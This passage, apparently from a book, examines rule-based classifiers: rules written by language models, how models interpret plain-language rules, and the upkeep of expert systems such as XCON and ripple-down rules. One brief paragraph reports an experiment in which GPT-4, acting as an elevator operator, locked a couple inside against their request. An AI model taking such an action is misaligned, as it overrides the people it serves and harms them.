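With 1,000 validation cases, this limit is about 4 points for a single rule set fixed in advance, and about 9 points after 20 yes-or-no answers. These are worst cases, and the actual figure is usually smaller. But the limits don't apply if the writer sees the misclassified validation cases, because each case reveals much more than a yes or no. RuleChef shows the language model such cases. Mitra and Mahmud's method does the same from the second round, so their validation cases are partly training cases.

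The team still needs its untouched held-out set for the final measurement. With 200 cases and an accuracy of 80 percent, the result has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. If the team revises the rules because of that result, it needs a new held-out set for the next measurement.

### Two studies of rules written by language models

In Medical Heuristic Learning, Xu and colleagues' method, a language model first writes a rule program from a statistical summary of the training data and a table of medical knowledge. In each later round, the model receives some of the program's training errors, including cases it classified correctly before the last edit, and makes a small change to the program. It may adjust one or two thresholds or weights, or add or remove up to two rules.

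The worked example, on critical care patients, had ten versions, v0 to v9. A new version didn't have to be better than the one before. At the end, the program compared all the versions on the validation cases, using the most important measure first and the others only to break ties. Choosing once among ten versions leaves much less room for overfitting than deciding separately on every edit.

Nine revisions could add at most 18 rules, because each could add no more than two. Xu and colleagues don't report how long the finished programs were, so it isn't clear whether a doctor could follow one by hand.

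The table gives percentage accuracy on test cases, averaged over three runs. The two tasks were to predict depression from blood measurements and to predict an outcome in critical care. Logistic regression is a standard method that adds up weighted inputs.

| Training examples | Depression: model's rules | Depression: CORELS | Depression: logistic regression | Critical care: model's rules | Critical care: CORELS | Critical care: logistic regression |
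|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.3 | 47.8 | 55.5 | 64.1 | 50.9 | 57.3 |
| 100 | 54.8 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 70.4 |
| 1,000 | 58.3 | 60.2 | 61.9 | 70.8 | 71.2 | 75.2 |
| 3,000 | 56.1 | 59.8 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.8 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the F1 score for patients who had the condition, and their rules had a higher score than CORELS at every training size. But half of the test patients had the condition, so labelling every patient positive would give an F1 of 0.667. On the depression task, their rules scored below that baseline, between 0.587 and 0.623. CORELS was more accurate on both tasks with 100 or more training examples.

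The model's rules did have a clear advantage in critical care with ten examples. Their accuracy there was 64.1 percent, but it was 57.0 percent without the statistical summary and the medical knowledge. Outside knowledge can help a rule writer avoid accidental patterns when there are hardly any data, much as meaningful column names helped CLIPPER. More data didn't steadily improve the rules, though. Accuracy in critical care was 70.0 percent with 100 examples and only 60.8 percent with 500. Without the matching training scores, these test scores don't show how much the rules overfitted.

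Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, had GPT-5.2 write rules in code to pick out company founders likely to succeed. Their data covered 4,500 founders, of whom 9 percent had succeeded. In each of two rounds, they gave the model data on 60 successful and 60 unsuccessful founders, and it wrote 30 rules. A program then tested the rules on all 4,500. To pass, a rule had to match between 1 and 50 percent of founders, and those founders had to succeed more often than average, by a margin that chance alone would produce less than 5 percent of the time. A weighted formula combined the rules that passed.

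The number of examples in the prompt affected how narrow the rules were. When the prompt included only 50 founders, just 30 percent of the model's rules met the coverage limits, and most matched fewer than 1 percent of founders. Mahesh and colleagues attributed this to overfitting to the examples in the prompt.

Before the second round, the program gave the model feedback on which groups of founders the first rules had handled badly. The model then wrote more specialised rules. Average coverage among the rules that passed the test for chance fell from 18.2 to 5.8 percent. The classifier's precision rose from 30.6 to 37.5 percent, and its recall fell from 21.0 to 16.3 percent. The first classifier picked about 278 founders, 85 of them successful, and the second picked about 176, 66 of them successful. An investor with time for few meetings might prefer the second, but it missed 19 more of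 the 405 successful founders.

Mahesh and colleagues also report that a combined score, which gives precision more weight than recall, fell from 27.7 to 25.0 percent. But the precision and recall they report for the second round give a score of about 29.8 percent, so it is unclear whether the classifier got better or worse by this measure.

The strongest rule of the second round selects founders with experience in cybersecurity. It matched only 17 people, but about ten had succeeded. If each had a 9 percent chance of success, a result that good would happen less than once in two million tries, so even a search through 10,000 conditions would be unlikely to produce it by luck. However, the study's own minimum of 45 founders should have excluded this rule, along with three of the other four strongest rules from that round.

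The precision of 37.5 percent is probably too high. Mahesh and colleagues measured it by cross-validation, in which a program divides the data into five parts and tests the formula on each part after fitting it to the other four. But they had already selected the rules using all 4,500 founders, including those in each test part. To avoid this, they would have had to write and filter the rules again for each part, without looking at its founders.

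### Whether readable rules overfit less

Angelino and colleagues cite statistical learning theory as a reason to look for the simplest model that does best on the training cases. The formula for validation cases also applies to training cases if *H* counts every rule set the learner could have chosen. If a learner builds two-class rule lists from 1,000 training cases, with one condition per rule chosen from 10,000 conditions, the true error of a three-rule list is at most about 13 percentage points above its training error, with 95 percent confidence. The limit rises to 39 points with 30 rules and to almost 100 with 200 rules, which is effectively no guarantee.

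This is an argument for short rule sets, whether or not people can read them. Replacing every condition with a meaningless code would change neither *H* nor the limit. Long rule sets can overfit even when every line is clear. For example, mySociety's 1,500 patterns made no mistakes on the training motions but many on new ones.

Readability can still help indirectly, because a person who sees "Tuesday" in a rule about double charges can question it. This works only if the reader knows the subject and checks coverage as well as precision, which participants in the study by Fürnkranz and colleagues didn't do when they judged film rules.

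A language model can make accidental conditions harder to spot by giving reasons for them. In Xu and colleagues' method, the instructions require every branch of the program to have a comment explaining its medical rationale or purpose. Even a threshold that fits an accident of the training data would come with an explanation. To find out whether the threshold helps, a doctor would have to test the program with and without it on patients whose records were not used to write the rules.

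## When a language model applies the rules

A condition such as "the patient is unstable" doesn't specify which patients count as unstable. When a language model applies the condition, the model makes that decision, so the written rules are only part of the classifier. A threshold in code, by contrast, has the same effect every time a program runs it, even if it reflects a chance pattern in the training data.

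For a coded rule program *P*, the function *h<sub>P</sub>* from cases to classes depends only on *P*. For rules in plain language, it also depends on the model *M* that applies them, so one might write it *h<sub>P,M</sub>*. If the shop switches to a new model, it has a new classifier, even if the rules are unchanged.

The first rule in the shop's list has ten words: "If the message reports a safety hazard, it is urgent." Consider three messages:

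- "The toaster smells of burning, but I think it's only crumbs."
- "My toddler has pulled a button off the teddy bear."
- "Your courier left the parcel on the stairs and I nearly broke my neck."

The rule does not specify whether a danger counts if the customer dismisses it, whether a button matters more when there is a toddler, or whether the hazard has to come from the product, so the model has to decide when it applies the rule. A programmer might need pages of code to cover all these questions, but the code would at least show what had been decided. The short rule looks simpler because the model makes the complicated decisions internally.

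*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives a stranger example. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a person come to harm through inaction. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 decided to lock the couple in, which few people who read the laws would have predicted.

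Three different failures can make a model's answers depart from what the rules' writer meant, and each needs its own test.

| Failure | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Models, or repeated runs, interpret a rule differently | Change the model, or run the same one again | The same message gets different classes |
| The model follows its own view instead of the rule | Reverse the rule | The answers stay the same |
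| The model misses rules in a long set | Add rules that don't apply to the test messages | Accuracy falls |

### Different readings of the same rule

He et al. had five language models judge whether a chatbot's replies complied with 56 rules, adapted from the principles that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those 20, in over 85 percent. One of the two requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to apply when a user asks for a soup recipe. The shop's rules are narrower and should cause less disagreement, but the staff would have to run several models on their own messages to measure it.

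One remedy is to tell the model how to interpret the rules. He et al. tried twelve instructions based on principles that judges use for statutes, such as keeping to the narrow meaning of the text or following its broader purpose. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, without such an instruction. The shop could add, "If it is unclear whether something is a hazard, treat it as one," which would settle the case of the toaster but perhaps not that of the stairs.

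Another remedy is to reword the rule. He and colleagues measured disagreement on a scale from 0, where all interpretations give the same answer, to 1, where they split evenly. A rule that a reply "must discourage and oppose" torture and slavery scored 0.265. When they changed it to "must not promote or condone", the score fell to 0.027. The new wording probably removed the disagreement by asking for less, since most conversations have nothing to do with torture, and a reply such as a soup recipe can follow the new rule without opposing torture. But most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

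Rewording a definition can change a model's labels even when the meaning stays the same. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) tested three models on six concepts. Replacing a definition with a competing one changed 2.9 to 61.0 percent of the labels, and paraphrasing it changed 1.4 to 22.2 percent. If the shop's staff redefine "hazard" and 5 percent of messages change class, they should also test a paraphrase of the old definition, because rewording alone might have changed as many.

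Models can disagree because the written rules are incomplete. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines codebooks, the written instructions that researchers give to people who label texts. It suggests that some boundaries between categories depend on training, discussion and habits that were never written into the codebook. The shop's experienced staff may all agree about the parcel on the stairs because they once talked about a similar case, but a model has only the written rules.

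### When the model's own view wins

Suppose the shop tests 100 messages that report a double charge and no hazard, and the model marks 95 of them urgent, as the rule requires. The staff then delete the rule, and the model still marks 88 urgent, presumably because double charges sound urgent. Finally, they reverse the rule, so that a double charge is ordinary, and the model still marks 30 urgent. For those 30, its tendency to mark double charges urgent outweighed the written rule. The first test could not reveal this because the rule and the tendency both led to the same label.

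*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) makes the same point about labelling in general. A model may rely on a category's written definition, on what its name suggests, or on labelled examples in the prompt. When all three point to the same class, a standard accuracy score can't show which the model used. A model could ignore every rule and go by the names "urgent" and "ordinary". In *Codebook LLMs* (2024), two small models did worse when the researchers replaced meaningful labels with neutral ones, and also when they gave each definition another category's name. The shop can try neutral labels by calling its classes A and B, but it has to change the names everywhere. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), which used similar tests on reports of political events, notes that some of the original names remained in its instructions and definitions.

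Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, measured how often a written policy changes a model's default answers. Two small models labeled 500 medical claims and 500 posts from a hate-speech collection "remove" or "allow", first without a policy, then under a more permissive policy and a stricter one. The permissive policy changed between 50.9 and 80.0 percent of "remove" labels to "allow". The stricter policy changed between 10.2 and 67.4 percent of "allow" labels to "remove". The lowest rate was for Llama 3.1 8B on medical claims.

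These figures probably overstate how often the models failed to follow the strict policy. For that policy, Barreto and colleagues counted every case that the model had originally allowed. But the strict medical policy still permits claims that mainstream medicine supports, so a model that kept allowing such a claim was counted as resisting the policy when it was following it. A fair reversal test uses only cases in which the new rule clearly requires a different answer.

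Tests of rule-following should also change the rule while keeping the case the same. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) trained a model on pairs of situations that differed in one condition, which changed the correct action. On new pairs, the model got both situations right 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a baseline. The paper does not call this rule-following, because the model might have learned which facts go with which actions without using the stated rule. To rule this out, one would have to change only the rule and compare the results with runs in which the rule is missing or shuffled.

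Image classifiers often fail such a test. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that several models could spot risky images but did not consistently change their decisions when a different policy applied to the same image. *CoPE* (2025) uses the test's idea for training. Its training data include contradictory policies that require different labels for the same content, so a model can be accurate only by using the policy text. This works only if the policies are clear, because a model can do well on a vague policy by learning what people generally find objectionable.

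Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI's technical report on its two policy-reading models, warns that the models' written reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy they are supposed to interpret.

### How many rules a model can follow at once

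In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules to follow in one piece of writing. The rules covered things a program can check, such as required words, forbidden words and the number of paragraphs. With 80 rules, no response obeyed them all, whether the rules came as a bulleted list, plain lines, prose or a table.

That sounds worse than it is. If a model obeys each rule 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the share of responses that obey all 80 is:

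0.95<sup>80</sup> ≈ 0.017

So a model could follow nearly all the rules and still almost never produce a perfect response. Classifying is easier than writing because most messages match only one or two of the shop's 200 rules. The model can overlook the others without changing the class, but it has to notice the ones that match.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) measures success rule by rule. Each rule is an instruction to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an older small model, could handle about 37 or 38 rules before its share of correct replacements fell below 95 percent. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit was about 18 or 19 rules.

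OpenAI's technical report tests something closer to classification. Models received several content policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3 percent of texts, and gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, for 43.2 percent. This measure is also strict. With five policies and independent mistakes, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each policy would get all five right for only about 47 percent of texts. OpenAI gives no score for the same texts with one policy at a time, so it is unclear how much combining the policies lowers accuracy.

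The shop can measure that harm by taking messages that the double-charge rule decides and adding 10, 50 and 150 rules to the list that don't match any of them. The correct answers stay the same, so any drop in accuracy comes from the longer list.

### One rule at a time or all together

The alternative is to have the model judge each rule separately and leave the final decision to a formula. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RLIE*, compared the two approaches. In their method, a language model writes up to ten rules in plain language, for example that people share a tweet more if its wording is emotional or dramatic. It then applies each rule to each text and answers 1 if the rule favours the positive class, −1 if it favours the other, and 0 if it doesn't apply. Logistic regression combines the answers:

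probability of the positive class = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>), where *s* = *b* + *β*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + … + *β<sub>m</sub>z<sub>m</sub>*

Here *z<sub>j</sub>* is the answer for rule *j*, *β<sub>j</sub>* is the rule's weight and *b* is a constant. The program learns the weights from labelled texts and can set a useless rule's weight to 0. After each round, the language model receives the texts with the largest errors and proposes new or revised rules.

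Yang and colleagues then gave the same finished rules to the language model all at once and had it classify the texts itself. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over six tasks, which included spotting fake reviews and predicting which of two tweets people would share more.

| Who makes the final decision | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, from separate judgements | 73.5 | 71.4 | 69.7 |
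| Model, given all the rules | 70.8 | 69.2 | 67.1 |
| Model, given the rules and their weights | 68.6 | 68.8 | 65.5 |
| Model, given rules, weights and the formula's answer | 71.7 | 69.1 | 68.5 |

The formula was more accurate than the language model given all the rules in 16 of the 18 combinations of task and model. Its average lead was 2.5 percentage points, and its largest was 7.0. Telling the model the weights lowered its accuracy by an average of 1.4 points. Even when given the formula's answer, the model was 1.8 points less accurate than if it had repeated that answer.

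The formula's lead may not come only from judging each rule separately, because its weights were also fitted to labelled data. Separating the two effects would require a version that judges each rule separately and then takes an unweighted vote. The rules also describe tendencies that have to be weighed against one another. In the shop's list, the first matching rule decides, so a formula might help less.

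Separate judgements also make mistakes easier to trace, whether or not they improve accuracy. When Yang and colleagues' classifier makes a mistake, a person can see the model's answer for each rule and how much each answer counted. With all the rules in one prompt, a person can see only the final class and whatever reasons the model gives. However, separate judgements require one call to the model for each rule.

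### Instructions from one model to another

*It's 2025* (Baker, 2025) describes Narrative Learning, a method in which the written text is, at least in name, the whole model. An "overseer" model writes instructions in plain language, and a cheaper "underling" model applies them to one case at a time. The first instruction is "choose randomly". After each round, the overseer receives the scores and some right and wrong answers, then writes a new version. This continues until three rounds pass without improvement on the validation cases. The final classifier takes a majority vote of three sets of instructions.

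Baker disguised the data to stop the models from using what they had learned in training. Passengers on the *Titanic* became patients in a medical trial, and tumours became exoplanets. Baker also made up three small datasets. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out cases.

| Dataset | Narrative Learning | Best of six standard readable models | Always the most common class |
|---|---|---|---|
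| *Titanic* survival | 78.4 | 76.5 | 46.3 |
| Breast cancer | 89.4 | 85.2 | 38.9 |
| German credit | 68.1 | 71.0 | 69.1 |
| Espionage (invented) | 85.0 | 83.2 | 31.5 |
| Time travel insurance (invented) | 80.0 | 62.1 | 23.1 |
| Magic potions (invented) | 75.0 | 68.3 | 31.5 |

Narrative Learning comes first on five of the six datasets, but there is something wrong with the figures. The datasets have two classes and are mostly well balanced, so always predicting the most common class should be right about half the time or more. On one dataset, the table reports only 23.1 percent accuracy for this baseline. The espionage data have no noise and a straight line separates the classes, so logistic regression should be almost perfect, yet it gets 68.3 percent. Baker's text reports 100 percent accuracy on the potions data, but the table gives 75.0 percent. Until someone explains these results, they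 are poor evidence that the method beats standard models.

Baker also asked whether the instructions were becoming harder to understand as language models improved, and used a word statistic to find out. Herdan's law relates the number of different words in a text, *V*, to its total number of words, *n*:

*V* = *kn<sup>β</sup>*

A higher *β* means a more varied vocabulary. Baker puts children's books at about 0.5 to 0.6 and Shakespeare's plays at 0.8 to 0.9. The estimated *β* of the instructions rose by 0.000146 a day, or about 0.05 a year. At that rate, they would go from the level of a children's book to that of Shakespeare in roughly six years. The trend was not statistically significant, and Baker concludes that the instructions are unlikely to become too difficult for many years. But there were too few data points to confirm the rise or rule it out.

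Even a precise value of *β* would describe only the vocabulary. A list of 200 rules that reuses the same thirty words would have a very low *β* but would still be very hard to follow. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) similarly finds that word-frequency statistics don't capture whether an explanation works as a narrative.

Baker's examples show the gap. One set of instructions for the *Titanic* data gives the fare a weight of 40 percent and calls for "Quadratic scoring with asymmetric uncertainty zones", but supplies no formula, so a reader has no way to calculate an answer. The underling still has to return a class, so whatever accuracy these instructions achieve depends on how it fills in what is missing. Anyone could apply another set by the same overseer, which predicts survival for second-class passengers who paid more than 20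 and for two other groups defined just as exactly. A simulation test with human readers would distinguish the two sets, but Baker leaves such tests, and the effect of changing the underling, to future work.

### A tree of plain-language tests

*Large Language Models Are Interpretable Learners* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes LLM-based Symbolic Programs, which are decision trees with a short plain-language instruction at each branching point. The language model applies the instruction, and ordinary code uses its answer to choose the next branch. For each case, the model is therefore given only the few instructions on one path.

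A language model also builds the tree. It writes a rule for the first branching point from a sample of labelled cases. The program applies the rule and sends each case down the branch that matches the answer. It then finds the branch with the most errors and has the model write a new rule for the cases there. Most of the finished trees need at most three steps.

On nine text tasks, the trees averaged 78.5 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the best of five other prompt-learning methods. On images of creatures from a video game, the figures were 96.8 and 76.4 percent. Unlike Baker, Wang and colleagues also had people apply the rules. Raters with no background in machine learning classified 90.4 percent of the creatures correctly by following the trees, and 72.7 percent with an older kind of tree that branches on whether a patch from one image appears in another.

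The instructions aren't always true when read alone. In one tree, the first instruction ends by giving every remaining case the class "foo". Some of those cases belong to the class "sin", and later instructions correct them. So "foo" in the first instruction means "go to the next test", and a reader who stops there will get some cases wrong.

The trees' accuracy still depends on which model applies them. GPT-4 learned a tree for a puzzle with four classes and unambiguous conditions such as "x1=A1 and x3=C1". GPT-4 applied this tree with 99.5 percent accuracy, GPT-3.5 with 74.5 percent and Gemini 1.0 Pro with 57.7 percent. Newer models would probably do better on such a puzzle, but the result shows that removing vague words from the rules is not enough to make every model apply them in the same way.

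### Choosing between code and prose

Coded rules run exactly as written, which is a drawback when the writer forgot something. The keyword search misses the kettle that "bites", and it will also miss a power bank that "has puffed up like a pillow". A language model will probably recognise a failing battery, although nobody at the shop thought of batteries when they wrote the rule. The same general knowledge may lead the model to treat a pending double charge as urgent because the customer sounds desperate, despite the exception.

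More exact definitions reduce that risk but take away some of the benefit. If the shop defines a hazard as "anything that has already burned, cut or shocked someone", different models will agree more often, but they will classify the power bank as ordinary. As He and colleagues point out, lawmakers face the same choice between rigid rules and broad standards, and a legal system can use broad standards partly because higher courts review how judges apply them. A shop that uses broad conditions needs a similar review, such as a person who regularly checks a sample of the model's decisions.

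The two kinds of rule also differ in how people repair them. When the search misses the power bank, a programmer can add "puffed up" and know that the pattern will match that phrase from then on. When a model fails to apply an exception, the staff can rewrite the sentence, but they can't tell whether the new wording will work until they run it.

Most rule sets can use both code and a language model. The shop's payment system already records whether a charge is pending, so code should check that and leave the model to judge conditions such as hazards. Judging 200 plain-language conditions one at a time for 500 messages a day could take up to 100,000 model calls a day. In a rule list, the program can stop at the first match, so placing the rules that match often near the top saves the most calls, provided that moving them doesn't change any answers.

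The staff should also record which version of the model they tested. When the supplier replaces it, the new version may apply every plain-language condition slightly differently, and the staff can find out only by running the stored messages again.

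## Rule sets maintained by people over years

Rules in code don't depend on a supplier's model, but people still have to revise them when answers turn out wrong or the world changes. The longest record of this work comes from the expert systems of the 1980s. Two of them, one for thyroid tests and one for computer orders, worked well enough to be used regularly for years but became hard to change.

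### GARVAN-ES1

The rule-based system GARVAN-ES1 added comments to thyroid test results at the Garvan Institute in Sydney to help family doctors interpret them. Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that it went into routine use in 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. Its developers kept extending it while doctors relied on it, and by the time it had about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses, it was difficult to maintain.

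*Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989), a rule file with the same measurements and the same numbered diagnoses, appears to be a late version. Its rule 22310 concludes that a patient's results fit thyrotoxicosis, an excess of thyroid hormone. The rule has 30 conditions, 20 of them different, and works roughly like this:

- Either two hormone results are missing (one of them may instead be slightly low), another is clearly raised, and none of seven facts about the patient applies,
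- or the results fit one of three other patterns, and none of four facts about the patient applies.
- In both cases, at least one of two further measurements must not be low.

The file doesn't include earlier wordings of the rule or reasons for its conditions, but some of their purposes are fairly clear from other rules. The rule excludes patients on thyroid hormone, since their tablets can explain a raised level. The last line excludes a pattern that other rules attribute to a shortage of the protein that carries the hormone. The condition that the patient has no tumour appears twice but has no effect, because an earlier rule marks every tumour patient as possibly taking thyroid hormone, and rule 22310 already excludes patients marked that way.

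Five of the 20 conditions are names such as "utsh_vhft4", which six other rules define. A doctor checking one patient by hand has to find those rules first, and this kind of search slowed readers in the alien experiments.

The file has other faults. One rule includes an alternative that requires the same result to be both missing and normal. This does no harm, because the rule above it covers the patients the alternative was probably meant for. Another rule appears twice, with identical conditions but different class codes. Five rules carry the note "possibly wrong see ken".

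The file has only about 220 numbered rules, far fewer than 650. Gaines and Compton may have counted each alternative inside a rule separately.

### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most orders were unique. DEC's XCON program, originally called R1, added missing parts to an order and worked out how everything fitted together. It used if-then rules that people wrote and revised by hand, although its task wasn't classification.

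McDermott, who developed the program, recalls in *The Formative Years* (1981) that the first version had about 250 rules and took three months of one person's work. Experts then looked for mistakes in its output. Discussing each mistake led to a rule that fixed it and often to several more for related situations. Five months later there were about 750 rules. McDermott remarks that the program needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. In a test on 50 orders, it made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. The experts needed eight hours to check the first order and about an hour for most of the others.

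After seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*). That is roughly 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change. Wright (1993) considers the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the system's most serious drawback.

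XCON's rules were probably hard to maintain more because of how they interacted than because of unclear wording. McDermott translates one rule into English, and its eight conditions would make sense to an engineer. But when two rules matched, XCON often chose the one that matched all the same facts as the other plus some more. A new special-case rule could therefore override an old general one, even though neither referred to the other. Each rule also changed the stored facts, which determined which rules could apply next. McDermott grouped the rules by task, which must have limited these effects, but anyone editing a rule still had to know much more than its text.

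DEC developed a rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier, and began rewriting XCON in it. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version before it was finished, so they could judge whether its design was likely to help, but not whether it would still be easy to change after seven years of revisions. A direct test would have timed the same changes in both versions and repeated the comparison once the new one had grown.

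### Why the revisions continued

Wright reports that DEC estimated that 40 to 50 percent of XCON's product knowledge changed each year. Many revisions must therefore have reflected new products, and better initial rules would not have prevented them.

Medical rules go out of date too. Gaines and Compton divided 43,472 thyroid cases from late 1979 to early 1990 into eight consecutive blocks. They had a program learn rules from each block, then tested those rules on all the other blocks. The rules from the first block misclassified 0.5 percent of the cases in that block, 4.3 percent in the next, and 12 to 14 percent in each of the last four. The worst disruption came in 1984, when the hospital changed its procedures.

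Revision may never end, even in a field that stays the same. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, cites Compton's account of an expert system that always needed one more important change. A team that plans to finish its rules and then leave them alone will probably have to keep revising them.

### Correcting a rule with an exception

Compton and Jansen introduced ripple-down rules after their experience with GARVAN-ES1. Compton and Jansen blamed its upkeep problems on taking experts' justifications out of context, so their method ties every rule to the case that prompted it. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, describes the procedure:

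1. An expert sees that the program has given a case the wrong answer.
2. The program finds the rule responsible and shows the stored case that led someone to write it.
3. The expert gives the right answer and names a difference between the two cases.
4. The difference becomes the condition of a new rule, which the program adds as an exception to the old one.
5. The program stores the new case with the new rule, and checks that the older stored cases still get the right answers.

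The stored cases serve as regression tests. In the pure form of the method, nobody ever edits or deletes an old rule.

Suppose the shop starts with three rules, each with a stored case. Messages are ordinary by default ("When will my order arrive?"), safety hazards are urgent (the kettle that gave a shock), and double charges are urgent (a customer who paid twice for a lamp).

A customer then reports two charges for a rug, the second pending since yesterday. The double-charge rule marks the message urgent, but the staff want it marked ordinary. The program shows them the lamp message, in which both payments had gone through. The products differ too, but the staff choose the pending payment as the difference that matters and add an exception for it.

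The next mistake is in a message about a desk. The second charge has been pending for twelve days, and the new exception classifies the message as ordinary. The program shows the staff the rug message, where the charge had been pending for one day. Any limit between one and twelve days would separate the two messages. The staff choose ten because they know the bank normally releases a hold by then.

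Finally, a customer asks where a wreath is, because the funeral is tomorrow. Only the default rule applies, and it classifies the message as ordinary. The obvious difference between this message and "When will my order arrive?" is the funeral. A rule about funerals would fit hardly any other messages, so the staff write a rule for customers who need their order within two days.

The set now looks like this:

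- The message is ordinary,
  - unless it reports a safety hazard, which makes it urgent;
  - or else it reports a double charge, which makes it urgent,
    - unless the second charge is pending, which makes it ordinary,
      - unless it has been pending for more than ten days, which makes it urgent;
  - or else the customer needs the order within two days, which makes it urgent.

Each correction can change the answers only for messages that the corrected rule used to decide. The wreath rule can't affect the rug message, because the double-charge rule and its exception already decide that message's answer. If the staff had reworded the double-charge rule to cover only settled payments, the rug message would have gone on to the rules below, and the staff would have had to consider those rules too. Gaines and Compton give a similar reason for adding exceptions instead of editing rules.

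However, the method protects only the stored cases from a bad correction. Before the staff added the exception for pending charges, the rules would have correctly classified the desk message as urgent. The exception caused them to misclassify it, and nobody knew until the message arrived.

Something similar could have happened when Compton rebuilt the Garvan rules in this form. One patient had low thyroid hormones and high TSH, a hormone that normally rises when the thyroid is underactive. The rules gave the comment for an underactive thyroid, but the correct comment also mentioned a possible second illness. Gaines and Compton list three relevant differences between this patient and the stored one, but the expert added an exception that used only one of them, that the new patient was sick. *Thyroid Hormone Rules* also requires TSH to be only slightly raised for this comment, and that was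 another of the three differences. By that standard, the exception would give the wrong comment to a sick patient with very high TSH until somebody added a further exception.

The program can help by listing all the differences between the two cases. But Richards reports that many later systems dropped these lists because they were too long for experts to review.

### The record in pathology laboratories

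The rebuilt Garvan set had about 550 rules, which were simpler than the old ones. Gaines and Compton report that the rate of adding rules rose from about two a day to ten an hour. The form of the rules may not be the only reason for this increase, since it is easier to write rules for a task that earlier rules already cover.

New systems give better evidence. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, describes PEIRS, which commented on laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney for about four years. A trainee pathologist built its roughly 2,000 rules, all but 200 of them after it entered routine use. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the laboratory's 500 daily reports, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using it because a new information system couldn't exchange cases with it, not because it was difficult to maintain.

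Members of the PEIRS group founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which later sold the method to other laboratories. Its customers have built more than 800 rule sets, the largest with about 16,000 rules. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules to one set in its first year, and about 10 hours or less in each later year. After eight years it had 3,000 rules. The total is at most about 98 hours, or two minutes per rule, which agrees with the company's reported median of a minute or two. Richards adds that the time per rule does not depend on the size of the set, even with thousands of rules.

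This is a far better maintenance record than that of GARVAN-ES1 or XCON, although it comes mostly from people who developed the method. Compton owns a small share of the company, as the appendix discloses. The two-minute figure also excludes most of the work of finding mistakes, because timing starts after a pathologist has noticed a wrong comment and knows what is wrong with it.

The appendix gives no error rate for the comments. It reports that laboratories send out over 80 percent of patient-specific reports without a human check. This suggests that the laboratories trust the rules, but it also means fewer people can notice a mistake.

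### Rules by hand and rules by induction

The table compares the accuracy of all the rules on the same 1,514 test cases from the Garvan data. The programs ID3, which learns decision trees, and Induct, which learns ripple-down rules, both learned from 8,000 earlier cases.

| Method | Rules | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple-down rules written by hand | 550 | 2.8% |
| ID3 | 502 | 2.71% |
| Induct | 195 | 2.31% |

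The gap between the best and worst results is only about seven cases, which could easily be due to chance. The expert may also have seen the test cases already, because Gaines and Compton elsewhere describe the 550 rules as built from the whole collection of 9,514 cases.

The difference in size is much clearer. When Induct learned from all 9,514 cases, it needed 174 rules with 478 conditions to classify every one correctly. The handwritten rules had 731 conditions and averaged 1.3 per rule, about half as many as Induct's. The expert seems to have added the smallest difference that would fix each mistake, as with the sick patient, and such broad exceptions soon need their own exceptions. Induct could count all the relevant cases before choosing a condition, while the expert corrected one mistake at a time.

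A program like Induct needs labelled cases, though, and a new system may have hardly any. It can also use only the facts already recorded. Experts at St Vincent's added new facts to the system as they wrote rules. After coming across the desk message, the shop's staff could likewise start recording how long a charge has been pending, but no program could learn a rule about that time from data that don't include it.

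*Paul Compton's home page* describes a method that uses a learned classifier's answer as the default and has people add ripple-down rules only where the classifier makes mistakes. The shop could use this method to correct a classifier it can't read, but the written exceptions would explain only the answers they change.

### Easy to correct and hard to survey

Local exceptions lead to repetition. Suppose the shop decides that a message is ordinary if a colleague is already handling the customer's case. The staff first notice the problem in a message about a double charge and add an exception to the rule for double charges. A month later they need the same exception for a charge that has been pending for twelve days, and then for a wreath. If the shop later limits the policy to cases opened in the past week, someone has to find and change all three exceptions.

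The same thing happens in a form of the method that allows several conclusions for one case. Richards gives an example in which two different rules mistake a toad for a frog, and the expert has to correct both. Richards replies that this isn't a major problem in practice, because experiments and simulations show that corrections usually go only two or three rules deep. Commercial software can also copy an exception to every other rule that would make the same mistake.

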